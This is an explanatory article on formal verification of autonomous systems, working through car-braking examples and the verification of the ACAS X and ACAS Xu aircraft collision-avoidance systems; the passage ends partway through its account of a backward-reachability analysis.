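# Formal verification of autonomous systems against behavioural constraints

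## What it means to check a system model against constraints

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computation to check whether a system meets its requirements. Computer scientists developed it for circuits and programs and have since applied it to autonomous systems, which are machines that decide for themselves what to do and when, such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, and surgical and household robots. The most important requirements for these machines are constraints on behaviour, such as never colliding or always stopping at a red light.

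The usual alternative is testing. A road test covers only the situations that come up during it, so a car that passes may still crash in others. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judged testing and simulation insufficient on their own for autonomous robots. A proof can cover every situation, but only in a mathematical description of the car, which somebody has to write accurately.

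In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed the logic that engineers still use to write many behavioural constraints. Clarke, Emerson, Queille and Sifakis developed the first automatic checking procedures in the early 1980s. By 2019, Luckcuck and colleagues were able to survey studies of care robots, surgical robots, pilotless aircraft and robot swarms. A more recent survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), deals mostly with neural-network controllers, which are much harder to analyse than hand-written rules.

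### A car, an obstacle and four terms

A model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that determines which complete courses of events, called runs, are possible. A constraint is a condition that runs must meet. A context is a set of starting states and environment behaviours, such as "wet road, car ahead braking".

In an example model, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It keeps that speed for a reaction time of 1 s, then brakes at 5 m/s² until it stops. In this model, 5 m/s² is the most the tyres can deliver on a dry road, and the car cannot steer. The constraint is that the car never moves past the obstacle's position, so stopping with the bumper just touching the obstacle satisfies it.

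A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², this is 400/10 = 40 m. The car travels another 20 m in the second before the brakes take effect, so it needs 60 m in all.

A result proved from this model may not hold for the real car. If the real brakes are weaker than 5 m/s², the car could crash even though the arithmetic is correct. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the environment as modelled and the one in which the machine operates. Formal methods check whether a product meets its specification (verification), which Luckcuck distinguishes from checking whether it is the right product (validation).

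### Four questions and their logical form

Engineers can put four questions to such a model before anyone gets hurt. Which constraints does the system violate in every run? In which contexts do violations occur? Which constraints can it not keep together? And which physical dynamics put a constraint at risk? To answer them one has to keep three claims apart. Write C for a context and φ for a constraint:

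- φ is kept in C: every run from C satisfies φ.
- φ can be violated in C: some run from C breaks φ.
- φ is always violated in C: every run from C breaks φ.

A constraint that can be violated differs from one that is always violated only where the context allows more than one run. A small change in the assumed reaction time can change which result applies. If the reaction may take any time up to 1 s, a car starting 50 m from the obstacle stops in time if it reacts within half a second and crashes if it is slower, so the constraint can be violated but is not always violated. If the reaction takes exactly 1 s, the car has only one possible run from 50 m. It hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, so the constraint is always violated.

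A tool establishes "always violated" by proving the negation of the constraint. For the car, it has to prove that every run from the context includes a moment when the car is past the obstacle. With the fixed 1 s reaction, this holds for all starting distances below 60 m. Below 40 m, even a controller that brakes instantly fails, so the violation is unavoidable, meaning that no controller could prevent it from the given state. Between 40 and 60 m, this car always crashes, but one that reacts quickly enough could avoid it. This difference affects what to repair. Better software can help at 50 m, but a crash from 35 m can only be prevented earlier, by making sure the car does not reach that distance at 20 m/s.

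The answer to the question about contexts is a condition on starting states. At 20 m/s, the condition is that the car starts less than 60 m from the obstacle. The general condition is d < vr + v²/2b, where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, r the reaction time and b the braking deceleration. It applies to every car that fits the model. Rules for a minimum following distance have a similar form, with a moving car in place of the obstacle.

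A conflict needs two constraints. Add the rule "brake no harder than 3 m/s²", which a manufacturer might adopt for the comfort of passengers. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 400/6 = 66.7 m, and with the reaction the car needs 86.7 m. Suppose it starts 75 m away. It can brake hard, stop in time and break the comfort rule, or it can brake gently, keep the comfort rule and crash. In logical form: some run satisfies φ₁, some run satisfies φ₂, and no run satisfies both. This is the case from 60 m up to 86.7 m. Below 60 m the car crashes too, but there the comfort rule is not to blame, since dropping it would not save anyone, and so there is no conflict. (Where other road users also make choices, "some run" must become "some controller, whatever the others do". That is a harder demand, and it is how an instruction to a robot can be harmless on paper and still impossible to carry out.)

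We can find out whether the physics puts a constraint at risk by comparing two models that differ only in one physical quantity. On a wet road, the same car may brake at only 4 m/s². It then needs 400/8 = 50 m to brake and 70 m in total. Starting distances between 60 and 70 m are safe on a dry road but always lead to a crash on a wet one, even though the controller and the constraint are the same.

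| Braking | Distance needed with instant reaction | Distance needed with 1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 5 m/s² | 40 m | 60 m |
| Wet road, 4 m/s² | 50 m | 70 m |
| Comfort rule, 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | 86.7 m |

The questions interact. On the wet road, the car cannot avoid the crash from 60 to 70 m, so the conflict between comfort and safety begins only at 70 m. On a dry road, the car could still avoid the crash in that range by giving up comfort, but in the rain it violates the safety constraint whatever it does.

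### A failed proof and a proof of violation

If an engineer tries and fails to prove that the car never collides from any starting distance between 50 and 70 m, the car may still avoid a collision from some of those distances. From 65 m, for example, it stops with 5 m to spare. A single run either satisfies the constraint or violates it, but a set of runs can include some that satisfy it and others that violate it. For such a set, the engineer can conclude only that the constraint can be violated.

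A failed proof attempt does not necessarily mean that the system can break the constraint. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) point out in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* that verification is not even semi-decidable for systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion, meaning that no procedure can confirm every true claim about such systems in finite time. A prover can therefore run out of time on a constraint that the system always satisfies, or its user can miss an idea the proof needs. Failing to find a proof is the weakest result. A counterexample, which is a concrete run that breaks the constraint, is stronger, and a proof of the negated constraint is stronger still.

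A failed proof can reveal bugs that tests might miss. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe a satellite whose decision-making software was supposed to return it to its path after a fault. They tried to prove that the software would always do this under suitable conditions, but could not. The attempt led them to several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was still recovering, and the software tried to send it to two places at once. This did not happen in every run, and a test without the badly timed request would have missed it.

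A successful check can also be vacuous. If a context contains no runs, every claim about "every run" is true, so a constraint is both "kept" and "always violated". For example, a modeller who mistakenly places the obstacle both more than 60 m and less than 40 m away can prove anything about the car's runs. Showing first that at least one run exists rules this out.

### Stating constraints and searching all runs

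Temporal logic is a language for constraints on runs. It adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always φ" requires φ to hold from now on. "Eventually φ" requires it to hold now or at some later moment. "φ until ψ" requires φ to hold until ψ becomes true, and ψ must eventually become true. Under this definition, a run in which the light never turns green violates "the car stands until the light is green", which whoever wrote the rule may not have intended. "Not always φ" means the same as "eventually not φ", which is why the negated collision constraint above took the form "at some moment past the obstacle". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building: it must keep revisiting two offices forever, never be in the conference room while the room is busy, and eventually go to the break room. A variant called signal temporal logic adds measured quantities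 and deadlines, such as "within 5 s the speed is zero". The example car meets this deadline exactly, taking 1 s to react and 4 s to brake. Temporal logic states the constraints unambiguously, and separate tools do the proving and searching.

A model checker explores every run of a finite-state model to check it against a constraint written in temporal logic. If it finds a run that breaks the constraint, it returns that run as a counterexample. If the search ends without finding one, this proves that the constraint holds in the model. Fisher and colleagues applied this method to the decision-making software of a pilotless aircraft, using rules from the British Rules of the Air, such as the requirement that two aircraft approaching head-on each turn right. They supplied the sensor reports at random, and the checker followed both branches wherever a report might or might not arrive. They verified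 the software's choices given its beliefs about its surroundings. They left other methods to check whether those beliefs were accurate and whether the aircraft then turned, arguing that no model of the real world is ever exact. Checking only the choices kept the problem finite, because high-level decisions mostly depend on yes-or-no reports rather than exact sensor values.

Physical quantities make checking every state difficult. Dividing a car's distance into 100 steps and its speed into 20 gives a model with 2,000 states. Adding a second such car raises the number to 4 million, and a third raises it to 8 billion. This growth is known as state explosion, and much of the work on model checking is about ways around it.

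One way to check a model against a constraint is to use a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. Older solvers handle only true-or-false variables, while newer ones also do arithmetic. The user describes a violation and the solver searches for it. If the user asks for a starting distance d between 50 and 70 m with d < 60, the solver may return 55, which is a counterexample. If the user also restricts d to 60 m and above, there is no solution, which proves that no violation exists in that range. A solver can also find conflicts between constraints. For a start at 70 m, no braking strength b satisfies both b ≤ 3 and 20 + 400/(2b) ≤ 70, because the second condition requires b ≥ 4, although each condition can be satisfied alone. For a system that makes many decisions, engineers write out the model for a fixed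 number of steps and search for a violation within them. If the solver finds none, the result covers only those steps unless a further argument extends it.

### Proofs about motion

A hybrid system is a model that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. In the car's case, the controller picks an acceleration a, and the position p and speed v then follow p′ = v and v′ = a, where the prime means rate of change, until the controller acts again. Engineers call this repeated alternation between controller and motion a closed loop. Quesel and colleagues build a series of such models for a car that must stop at a stop sign. They add the condition v ≥ 0 to the equations, because otherwise a braking car would come to a standstill and then roll backwards, which brakes cannot make a car do. They also add a clock that limits how long the motion may continue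 before the controller acts again. The model leaves open both the exact interval below that limit and the controller's choice among accelerating, coasting and braking, so that one proof covers many controllers, fast or slow.

The right tool for a hybrid system depends on its equations. If the only continuous quantities are clocks, whether the system can reach a given state is decidable, and a tool such as Uppaal can check this automatically. For linear equations, tools such as SpaceEx also search automatically, but the search may never end. For more complex equations, Quesel and colleagues describe a choice between numerical tools, which cover a limited period and known ranges of values, and theorem provers, which have neither limit but sometimes need human guidance.

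Their own prover, KeYmaera, works with differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer introduced in 2007. Its central formula is [α]φ, read "after every run of program α, φ holds". The program α contains both the controller's decisions and the differential equations. The companion formula ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run. Most safety claims have the form ψ → [α]φ: if ψ is true at the start, φ is true after every run. Symbolaris' *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems*, a reference page on the logic, gives the example of a train:

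v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m

Here z is the train's position, v its speed, b its braking power, and m the end of the track it has permission to use. If the condition on the left holds at the start, the train never passes m. For a vehicle that is already braking, the condition uses the same stopping distance as the car example. With v = 20 and b = 5, m − z must be at least 40.

In *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, Platzer (2024) works through a complete proof for a car with two possible accelerations. Each step replaces a claim about a program with claims about smaller programs. A choice between two actions becomes two claims that must both hold, and a sequence of actions becomes one claim nested in another. Where the differential equation has a simple solution, the proof substitutes it. For the braking car, it then remains to show that z + vt − bt²/2 ≤ m at every time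 t ≥ 0. The left side is greatest at t = v/b, which in the example is 4 s, when the car has covered 40 m. The inequality therefore holds exactly when the starting condition does. Statements of this kind about real numbers are decidable, although Quesel and colleagues warn that the worst-case complexity is doubly exponential.

Most differential equations have no such solution, so the proof must work without one. Consider the quantity e = v² − 2b(m − z). While the car brakes, v² and 2b(m − z) both change at the rate −2bv, so e stays constant. If e starts at or below zero, it stays there, and since v² cannot be negative, m − z cannot become negative either. This proves that the car never passes m, and the proof does not require calculating the car's position over time. A condition that the motion preserves in this way is called an invariant. A controller that makes repeated decisions also needs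 an invariant, which must be true at the start, remain true after each round of decision and motion, and imply the constraint. Platzer reports that for polynomial equations the logic can prove every true invariant and disprove every false one, but someone still has to find a useful candidate.

To prove that a constraint is always violated, one has to restrict which runs count. Programs in the logic may usually stop at any moment, so a claim about what holds "after every run" covers every moment along the way. That suits a safety claim, but it makes "after every run the car is past the obstacle" false even for a car that is certain to crash, because a run can stop before the car has moved. The claim should therefore cover only runs that end at standstill. From 50 m, every such run ends 10 m past the obstacle's position. This restricted claim would also be true if no run reached standstill,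 so one also proves with the ⟨α⟩ form that at least one does.

The method is still used for road vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models a controller from Autoware, an open-source software package for driverless cars, as a program that alternates between a control step and a stretch of motion. It uses the [α] form to state safety and the ⟨α⟩ form to state that the vehicle can reach a desired state.

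### Reachable sets, false alarms and simulation

Another family of methods calculates which states the system can reach. The forward reachable set contains all states that the system can get into from given starting states. If none of them is a collision, the system cannot collide from those starting states. For example, a car that starts 80 to 100 m from the obstacle stops 20 to 40 m short of it, so its forward reachable set contains no collision. The backward reachable set contains all states that can lead to a collision. For the car with its 1 s reaction time, these are the combinations of distance and speed with d < v + v²/10, which means distances below 20 m at 10 m/s, 60 m at 20 m/s and 120 m at 30 m/s. The states outside this set form a safe region, from which the given action provably leads to no violation. Manganaris and colleagues describe a version called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability,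 which treats disturbances as an opponent and computes the states from which the controller succeeds whatever the opponent does. On a grid, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Computers can seldom calculate these sets exactly, so the tools calculate a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. This is called over-approximation, and it can cause false alarms. Suppose a tool advances in steps of 1 s and assumes, to be safe, that the car keeps the speed it had at the start of each step. The speeds during braking are then 20, 15, 10 and 5 m/s, which gives a braking distance of 50 m instead of the true 40 m. Adding the 20 m travelled during the reaction time brings the total to 70 m. If the car starts 67 m away, the tool reports a possible collision, though the car would stop 7 m short. This counterexample is spurious because it is a run in the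 enlarged set that the model does not allow. With steps of 0.5 s, the braking estimate drops to 45 m and the total to 65 m, so the false alarm disappears. If the car starts 80 m away, even the calculation with 1 s steps proves that no collision can happen, and the proof is valid because the enlarged set includes every true run.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe. Over-approximation keeps a method sound but produces false alarms, so someone has to check each counterexample. If the over-approximation is too loose, the tool raises alarms almost everywhere and proves very little. According to Manganaris and colleagues, early methods for neural-network controllers had this problem because they enclosed the network's possible outputs in rectangular boxes that fitted badly, and the errors grew with every step.

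Falsification searches simulations for a run that breaks a constraint, often guided by a score for how close each run came to breaking it. It does not use an enlarged set, so any violation it finds is a true run of the simulated system. It also needs far fewer assumptions: the controller can be a neural network of any design, and the simulator can be a program that nobody could write down as equations. However, it cannot prove that no violation exists. If the car's starting distance is drawn at random between 59.9 and 100 m, about one start in 400 leads to a crash, so a batch of a hundred simulations has roughly a 78 per cent chance of containing no crashes.

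A simulation can be worth running even if it is not very faithful. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs a robot had shown in a field test.

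## Aircraft collision warnings: finding every encounter where the advice is unsafe

Airliners carry a collision warning system for the rare encounters that neither the pilots nor air traffic control have resolved in time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing the established system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in the 1970s and has since developed a successor, ACAS X. Both track nearby aircraft and give the pilot only vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min" or "do not climb".

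A violation, which engineers call a near mid-air collision, occurs when two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. The constraint is that the other aircraft (the intruder) must never enter a cylinder 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall centred on the equipped aircraft.

### Advice from an optimised table

TCAS follows geometric rules about flight paths. For ACAS X, the designers instead modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state, the chosen action and chance. They estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, with and without advice. They attached a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each advisory, because pilots may come to ignore a system that often interrupts them. A computer calculated the expected score of every advisory at every point on a grid of possible encounters.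 In flight, ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring grid points and issues the advisory with the best score. The options are 16 advisories and "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

The table holds scores and no rules, so an engineer cannot read through it and see why it favours a climb in one encounter and a descent in the next. Ordinary software testing, which tries to exercise each path through a program, does not help much either, since the decisions depend on the numbers in the table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, call such testing "hopelessly insufficient" here. (Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the table, which calls for different methods again.)

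No system could prevent every violation, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close for any advice that a pilot can carry out to keep them apart. Jeannin and colleagues therefore looked for encounters in which the table's advice can lead to a violation but another advisory would not. They worked with the developers, under FAA sponsorship, on the thirteenth version of the table.

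### The safe region of an advisory

The team first built a model of an encounter, separate from the one used to produce the table. Seen from above, both aircraft fly straight at constant speed. The intruder's vertical speed is also constant, but the pilot of the equipped aircraft may vary her vertical speed. When she follows an advisory, she accelerates vertically at g/4 or more, where g/4 is a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, or about 8 ft/s².

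Straight flight reduces the problem from three dimensions to two. If the aircraft will pass each other with a sideways gap of 300 ft, the intruder can only cut through a narrower part of the cylinder, with a half-width of √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft. The encounter is then equivalent to a head-on one with a cylinder that has a radius of 400 ft. If the gap is more than 500 ft, no violation is possible.

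Suppose the equipped aircraft is descending at 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min) when the pilot is advised to climb at 25 ft/s, and she reacts at once. Let v be her initial vertical speed, u the advised speed and a her acceleration. Until she reaches the advised speed, her height relative to the start after t seconds is vt + at²/2, which is a parabola. After that it is ut − (u − v)²/2a, a straight line. With these numbers she sinks another 39 ft, returns to her starting height after about 6 s, and then climbs at 25 ft/s. After 20 s she is 344 ft above where she started.

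This path is the minimum climb the advisory requires. The pilot may climb harder, so her aircraft could be anywhere on or above it. An intruder is therefore safe only if it stays below the cylinder, or horizontally clear of it, at every point along the path. The cylinder's lower edge, drawn at every position along the path, marks the border of the safe region. This border follows half a parabola down, a flat stretch 1,000 ft long beneath the lowest point, half a parabola up, and then a rising straight line.

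An intruder is flying level 10,500 ft ahead, and the two aircraft are closing at 500 ft/s. The intruder comes within 500 ft horizontally after 20 s, when the bottom of the cylinder is 244 ft above the equipped aircraft's starting height. The advice to climb is safe if the intruder is below that. If the intruder is 300 ft above the starting height, a pilot who does the minimum will be only 44 ft higher than the intruder when they meet. A pilot who climbs harder would clear it, so following the advice can violate the constraint but does not always. Advice to keep descending would have been safe.

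### Removing "at every moment"

The condition for a safe intruder is most naturally written with "for every time t" at the start. That wording suits a proof, but a computer cannot check infinitely many moments for each entry of a huge table. Some algorithms can turn such a condition into an equivalent quantifier-free formula, which has no "for every". However, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a longer account of the same project, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) judged that the algorithms available then would take too long.

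They worked out the formula by hand instead, with one inequality for each stretch of the border. On the final straight stretch, an intruder at horizontal distance r and relative height h, closing at speed c, is safe if

h < (u/c)(r − 500) − (u − v)²/2a − 100

In the example, the right-hand side is 500 − 156 − 100 = 244 ft. They then proved in KeYmaera that the formula they had written by hand is equivalent to the original condition.

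The safety proof is written in differential dynamic logic. It shows that if the intruder starts in the safe region, the aircraft are more than 500 ft apart horizontally or more than 100 ft apart vertically after every run of the modelled program. In each round of the program, ACAS X either keeps its advisory or picks a new one whose safe region contains the intruder, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft fly on for any length of time. The proof treats speeds, accelerations and the two separation distances as symbols, so it remains valid when the developers change these values or produce a new table.

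The safe region is smaller when the pilot reacts slowly. The model allows the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction at up to g/3 during the reaction time, and to start following the advisory only afterwards. "Clear of conflict" needs a different test because it gives the pilot no instruction to follow. Since ACAS X can issue new advice every second, the team counted "clear of conflict" as safe if some advisory would still be safe one second later.

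### Comparing the region with the table

The grid combines 101 horizontal distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles of approach, 45 height differences, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 33 states of the previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 resulting entries. Each check required only arithmetic on the current state, with no simulated flights, because the safe region already accounted for all future paths. The comparison in the 2016 paper still took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

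In this comparison, a counterexample is a table entry whose advisory fails the test even though another advisory would pass. There were 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent, with a pilot who reacts after 3 s, and 2.4 per cent with a pilot who reacts at once. These percentages are not collision probabilities, because the grid is finer where encounters are more dangerous, with steps of 50 ft for small height differences and up to 4,000 ft for large ones, and because the count ignores how often each encounter happens in real traffic.

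The other 97.7 per cent in the 2015 results includes both entries with a safe advisory and entries for which no advisory passes the test, so the results do not show how many violations were unavoidable. Jeannin and colleagues counted the second group separately in 2016 and found between 10.4 and 13.5 billion such entries, depending on the delay and acceleration they assumed, alongside 14.8 to 15.5 billion counterexamples. This count covered only the roughly 196 billion entries where the previous output was "clear of conflict". Counterexamples therefore make up between 7 and 8 per cent of the entries they considered, compared with 2.3 per cent in the 2015 results.

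Even the separate count gives only an upper limit on unavoidable violations. The team proved that an advisory is safe if it passes the test, but an advisory that fails may also be safe. An encounter where every advisory fails may therefore still have a safe one.

### When "do not climb" causes the collision

In one counterexample from the 2015 paper, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 50 ft/s (3,000 ft/min). The intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft higher, descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance shrinks by 180 ft every second, so it reaches zero after about 22 s.

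Without any advice, the two aircraft would be safe. They would reach the same altitude after 12 s, while still 1,840 ft apart, and the equipped aircraft would be about 1,000 ft above the other when they pass each other.

The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys immediately, she levels off after about 6 s, roughly 155 ft above her starting height. By the time the aircraft meet, the intruder has descended to 89 ft above her starting height, so they pass less than 70 ft apart vertically and with almost no horizontal distance. The advice has created the collision course, and "maintain climb" would have avoided it.

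Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and traced the behaviour mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. As a result, the developers began to improve the timing component. In the 2016 paper, which presents a similar "do not climb" case with different starting values, Jeannin and colleagues report that the developers had found the behaviour independently by simulation. Only the exhaustive comparison, however, could list every grid point where it occurs.

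Other counterexamples are marginal. In one, the intruder is 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min, and the table issues no advisory. The modelled pilot happens to climb during the next second, and by then even an immediate order to descend comes too late. Vertical separation falls to 99.84 ft, just below the 100 ft limit. The comparison counts this entry the same as the near head-on collision above.

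### How many of the counterexamples are real

The test checks whether an advisory would stay safe if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can change its advice during an encounter. It often issues a mild advisory, or none, at first, then strengthens or reverses its advice if the danger grows. An entry can therefore fail the test even though the system would correct itself in time. When the team simulated many of its counterexamples on the complete system, ACAS X resolved many of them with a later advisory. The designers regarded such cases as false alarms.

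In response, the team defined a weaker requirement in the 2016 paper. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advice can still make it safe. To test this, they calculated the lowest and highest positions the aircraft could reach by the time the pilot begins to follow a second advisory. They then tried the strongest advisory in the same direction as the first from the lowest position, and the strongest in the opposite direction from the highest (the positions are swapped if the first advisory is to descend). The first advisory passes if either one works. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

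The remaining cases are more worrying because no later advice covered by the test is certain to help. In one, the intruder is 1,500 ft away, 300 ft above and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the equipped aircraft descends at 2,000 ft/min. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. The pilot starts to comply after 5 s and could start to follow a second advisory after 7 s. ACAS X can order a descent of at most 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder would still descend onto the aircraft, and it is too late to climb out of the way. An initial advisory of "Do not descend" would have prevented this.

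The safeable test can still raise false alarms because it requires a single follow-up advisory that works for every position the aircraft may have reached by then, whereas ACAS X chooses the follow-up advisory based on the aircraft's actual position.

Other simplifications could instead hide violations. The model assumes that both aircraft have exact position and speed data. The comparison leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or for an intruder that has its own collision avoidance system. It also covers only the grid points. ACAS X interpolates between them, and an advisory that is not the best at any corner of a grid cell can be the best in the middle. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They proved that the safe regions are safe for all of the model's infinitely many states, but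 not that the table's advisories stay within those regions everywhere.

They discussed three ways to repair the system using the regions. The developers could penalise unsafe advisories heavily when they optimise the table, add the safe regions to the corrections made in flight, or install a monitor that checks the final advisory and replaces it if necessary. Such monitors also appear in work on road vehicles.

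### An intruder that manoeuvres

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the one most likely to make an entry look safer than it is. In a real emergency, the other pilot will probably try to get out of the way too, and both may climb. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption and models the encounter as a game between two pilots. Treating the intruder as an opponent, even though it may not be hostile, ensures that the proof covers its least helpful moves.

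Their proofs use differential game logic, an extension of differential dynamic logic in which two players make separate choices. In the version with vertical manoeuvres, the pilot of the equipped aircraft first picks an acceleration. The intruder may then change its own vertical acceleration, within a limit k, any number of times. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot cannot count on seeing these changes in time. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that she still has a winning strategy, which is to accelerate at g/4 + k until she reaches the advised vertical speed relative to the intruder, then accelerate at k. Whatever the intruder does, the relative acceleration in the first phase is at least g/4, as it was against an intruder flying straight, so the earlier safe region still applies unchanged.

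For this protection, the pilot needs to accelerate at 3g/8 instead of the usual g/4 if the intruder can accelerate at g/8. If her aircraft cannot manage that, the theorem does not apply. A pilot who responds with g/4 may not be safe against an intruder that accelerates towards her. The game also guarantees only that at least one response avoids a violation, and the pilot has to choose it, whereas in the 2015 model every response that complies with a safe advisory avoids one.

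Cleaveland and colleagues model horizontal manoeuvres separately. In this model, the intruder may vary the closing speed between zero and a fixed maximum, but may not turn round and chase the other aircraft. An advisory is safe only if it passes the test at every closing speed in that range, a stricter condition than before.

### Keeping the proofs up to date

When a model changes during development, its safety proof has to be carried over to the new version, and this used to take a lot of manual work. For example, the team had proved the model safe using the version of the safe region with the "for every time t" condition, and had also proved that condition equivalent to the quantifier-free formula. The equivalence depends on some basic assumptions, for instance that the closing speed is not negative, but the prover's replacement rule worked only for equivalences that hold without any. Transferring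 the proof by hand took more than 200 tactics, which are commands that each carry out part of a proof.

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, cut this to 16. Their logic can state that every outcome of one program is also a possible outcome of another. If that is true, any safety property of the second program also holds for the first. Their method works out which assumptions hold where the change occurs, so the user only has to prove that the replacement is correct there. The theorem about ACAS X is the same, but engineers can now carry it over to a changed model with much less effort.

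### ACAS X in service

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. US and European regulators have since permitted its use in commercial airspace, but it had not yet replaced TCAS, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. That article was written about a year after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025. A bill then before Congress would have pressed the FAA to plan for the widespread adoption of ACAS X. A later agreement in principle between lawmakers concerns receivers that show crews the traffic around them, and it still needs the approval of Congress, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026).

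The Potomac collision, which killed 67 people, happened at a height where the systems are designed not to give instructions to climb or descend. The FAA's programme manager, Neal Suchy, told investigators that both TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X would have given only a traffic alert, with no instruction to manoeuvre. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of the helicopter version of ACAS X gave the helicopter's crew a traffic alert 73 s before the collision.

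## Neural networks in place of the collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It tells the remote pilot to turn, not to climb or descend. Its five possible outputs are a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict". Like the airliner version, it looks up its advice in a large table of scores. Such a table grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe an encounter, and certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers therefore proposed neural networks that approximate the scores. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports that this cuts storage by a factor of 1,000 without slowing the system down or making its advice worse in simulations.

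A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer and, in these networks, replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs come close to the scores in the table. Which advisory scores best matters most in flight, so Julian and Kochenderfer penalised training errors much more heavily when they could change it. In VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system they built for research, nine networks totalling 103 KB replaced a 1.22 GB table. They gave the same advisory as the table 94.9 per cent of the time, but this figure does not show whether the disagreements are harmless.

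The ACAS Xu prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Only one network has to run at a time. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and heading relative to the equipped aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 parameters.

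### A correct answer that does not prevent the collision

Researchers first checked what a single network outputs for a given range of inputs. One property requires the network to advise a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A tool can prove this for every input in the range, but Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks" because the properties leave out how the aircraft moves and what the networks advise in the following seconds.

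For example, an aircraft that flies at 100 ft/s and turns at 3 degrees per second moves only about 256 ft sideways in 10 s. Suppose an intruder approaches head-on at 1,000 ft/s from 11,000 ft away, and the network immediately advises a strong turn and keeps advising it. After 10 s the two aircraft are about 260 ft apart, well inside the 500 ft limit, so they have had a near mid-air collision even though the network satisfied the property.

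To rule this out, one has to analyse the networks and the aircraft in closed loop. This is difficult because the system switches between networks and an encounter can begin in many different ways. Earlier closed-loop analyses of the ACAS Xu networks covered only small sets of starting states.

### Working backwards from every collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, covered the full range of starting states by working backwards from collisions. Their model assumes that the sensors are perfect, the equipped aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system would have to cope with much more, but it should at least be safe under these favourable conditions.

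They also changed the system to round the positions, heading and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can run it on each one and record the answer. The method works for networks of any size or design because it does not require analysing their layers.

The algorithm starts from all collision states. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. Bak and Tran divided the collision states into cells using a grid of 500 ft for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. This gives 4 positions, 11 speed ranges for the equipped aircraft, 12 for the intruder and 240 headings. Combining these with the five possible previous advisories and two vertical situations (the aircraft are at the same height throughout, or their vertical gap is closing) gives 1,267,200 partitions.

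For each partition, the algorithm computes where the aircraft were one second earlier. The last advisory fixes the turn rate, and for a fixed turn rate the calculation is linear, so the algorithm finds the exact set of predecessors. Suppose the aircraft meet while the intruder flies east at 600 ft/s and the equipped aircraft flies north at 900 ft/s. The last advisory was "clear of conflict", which in this model means flying straight on. One second earlier, the equipped aircraft was 600 ft east and 900 ft south of the intruder. On the 500 ft grid, the network receives the middle of the square containing that position, which is 750 ft east and 750 ft south.

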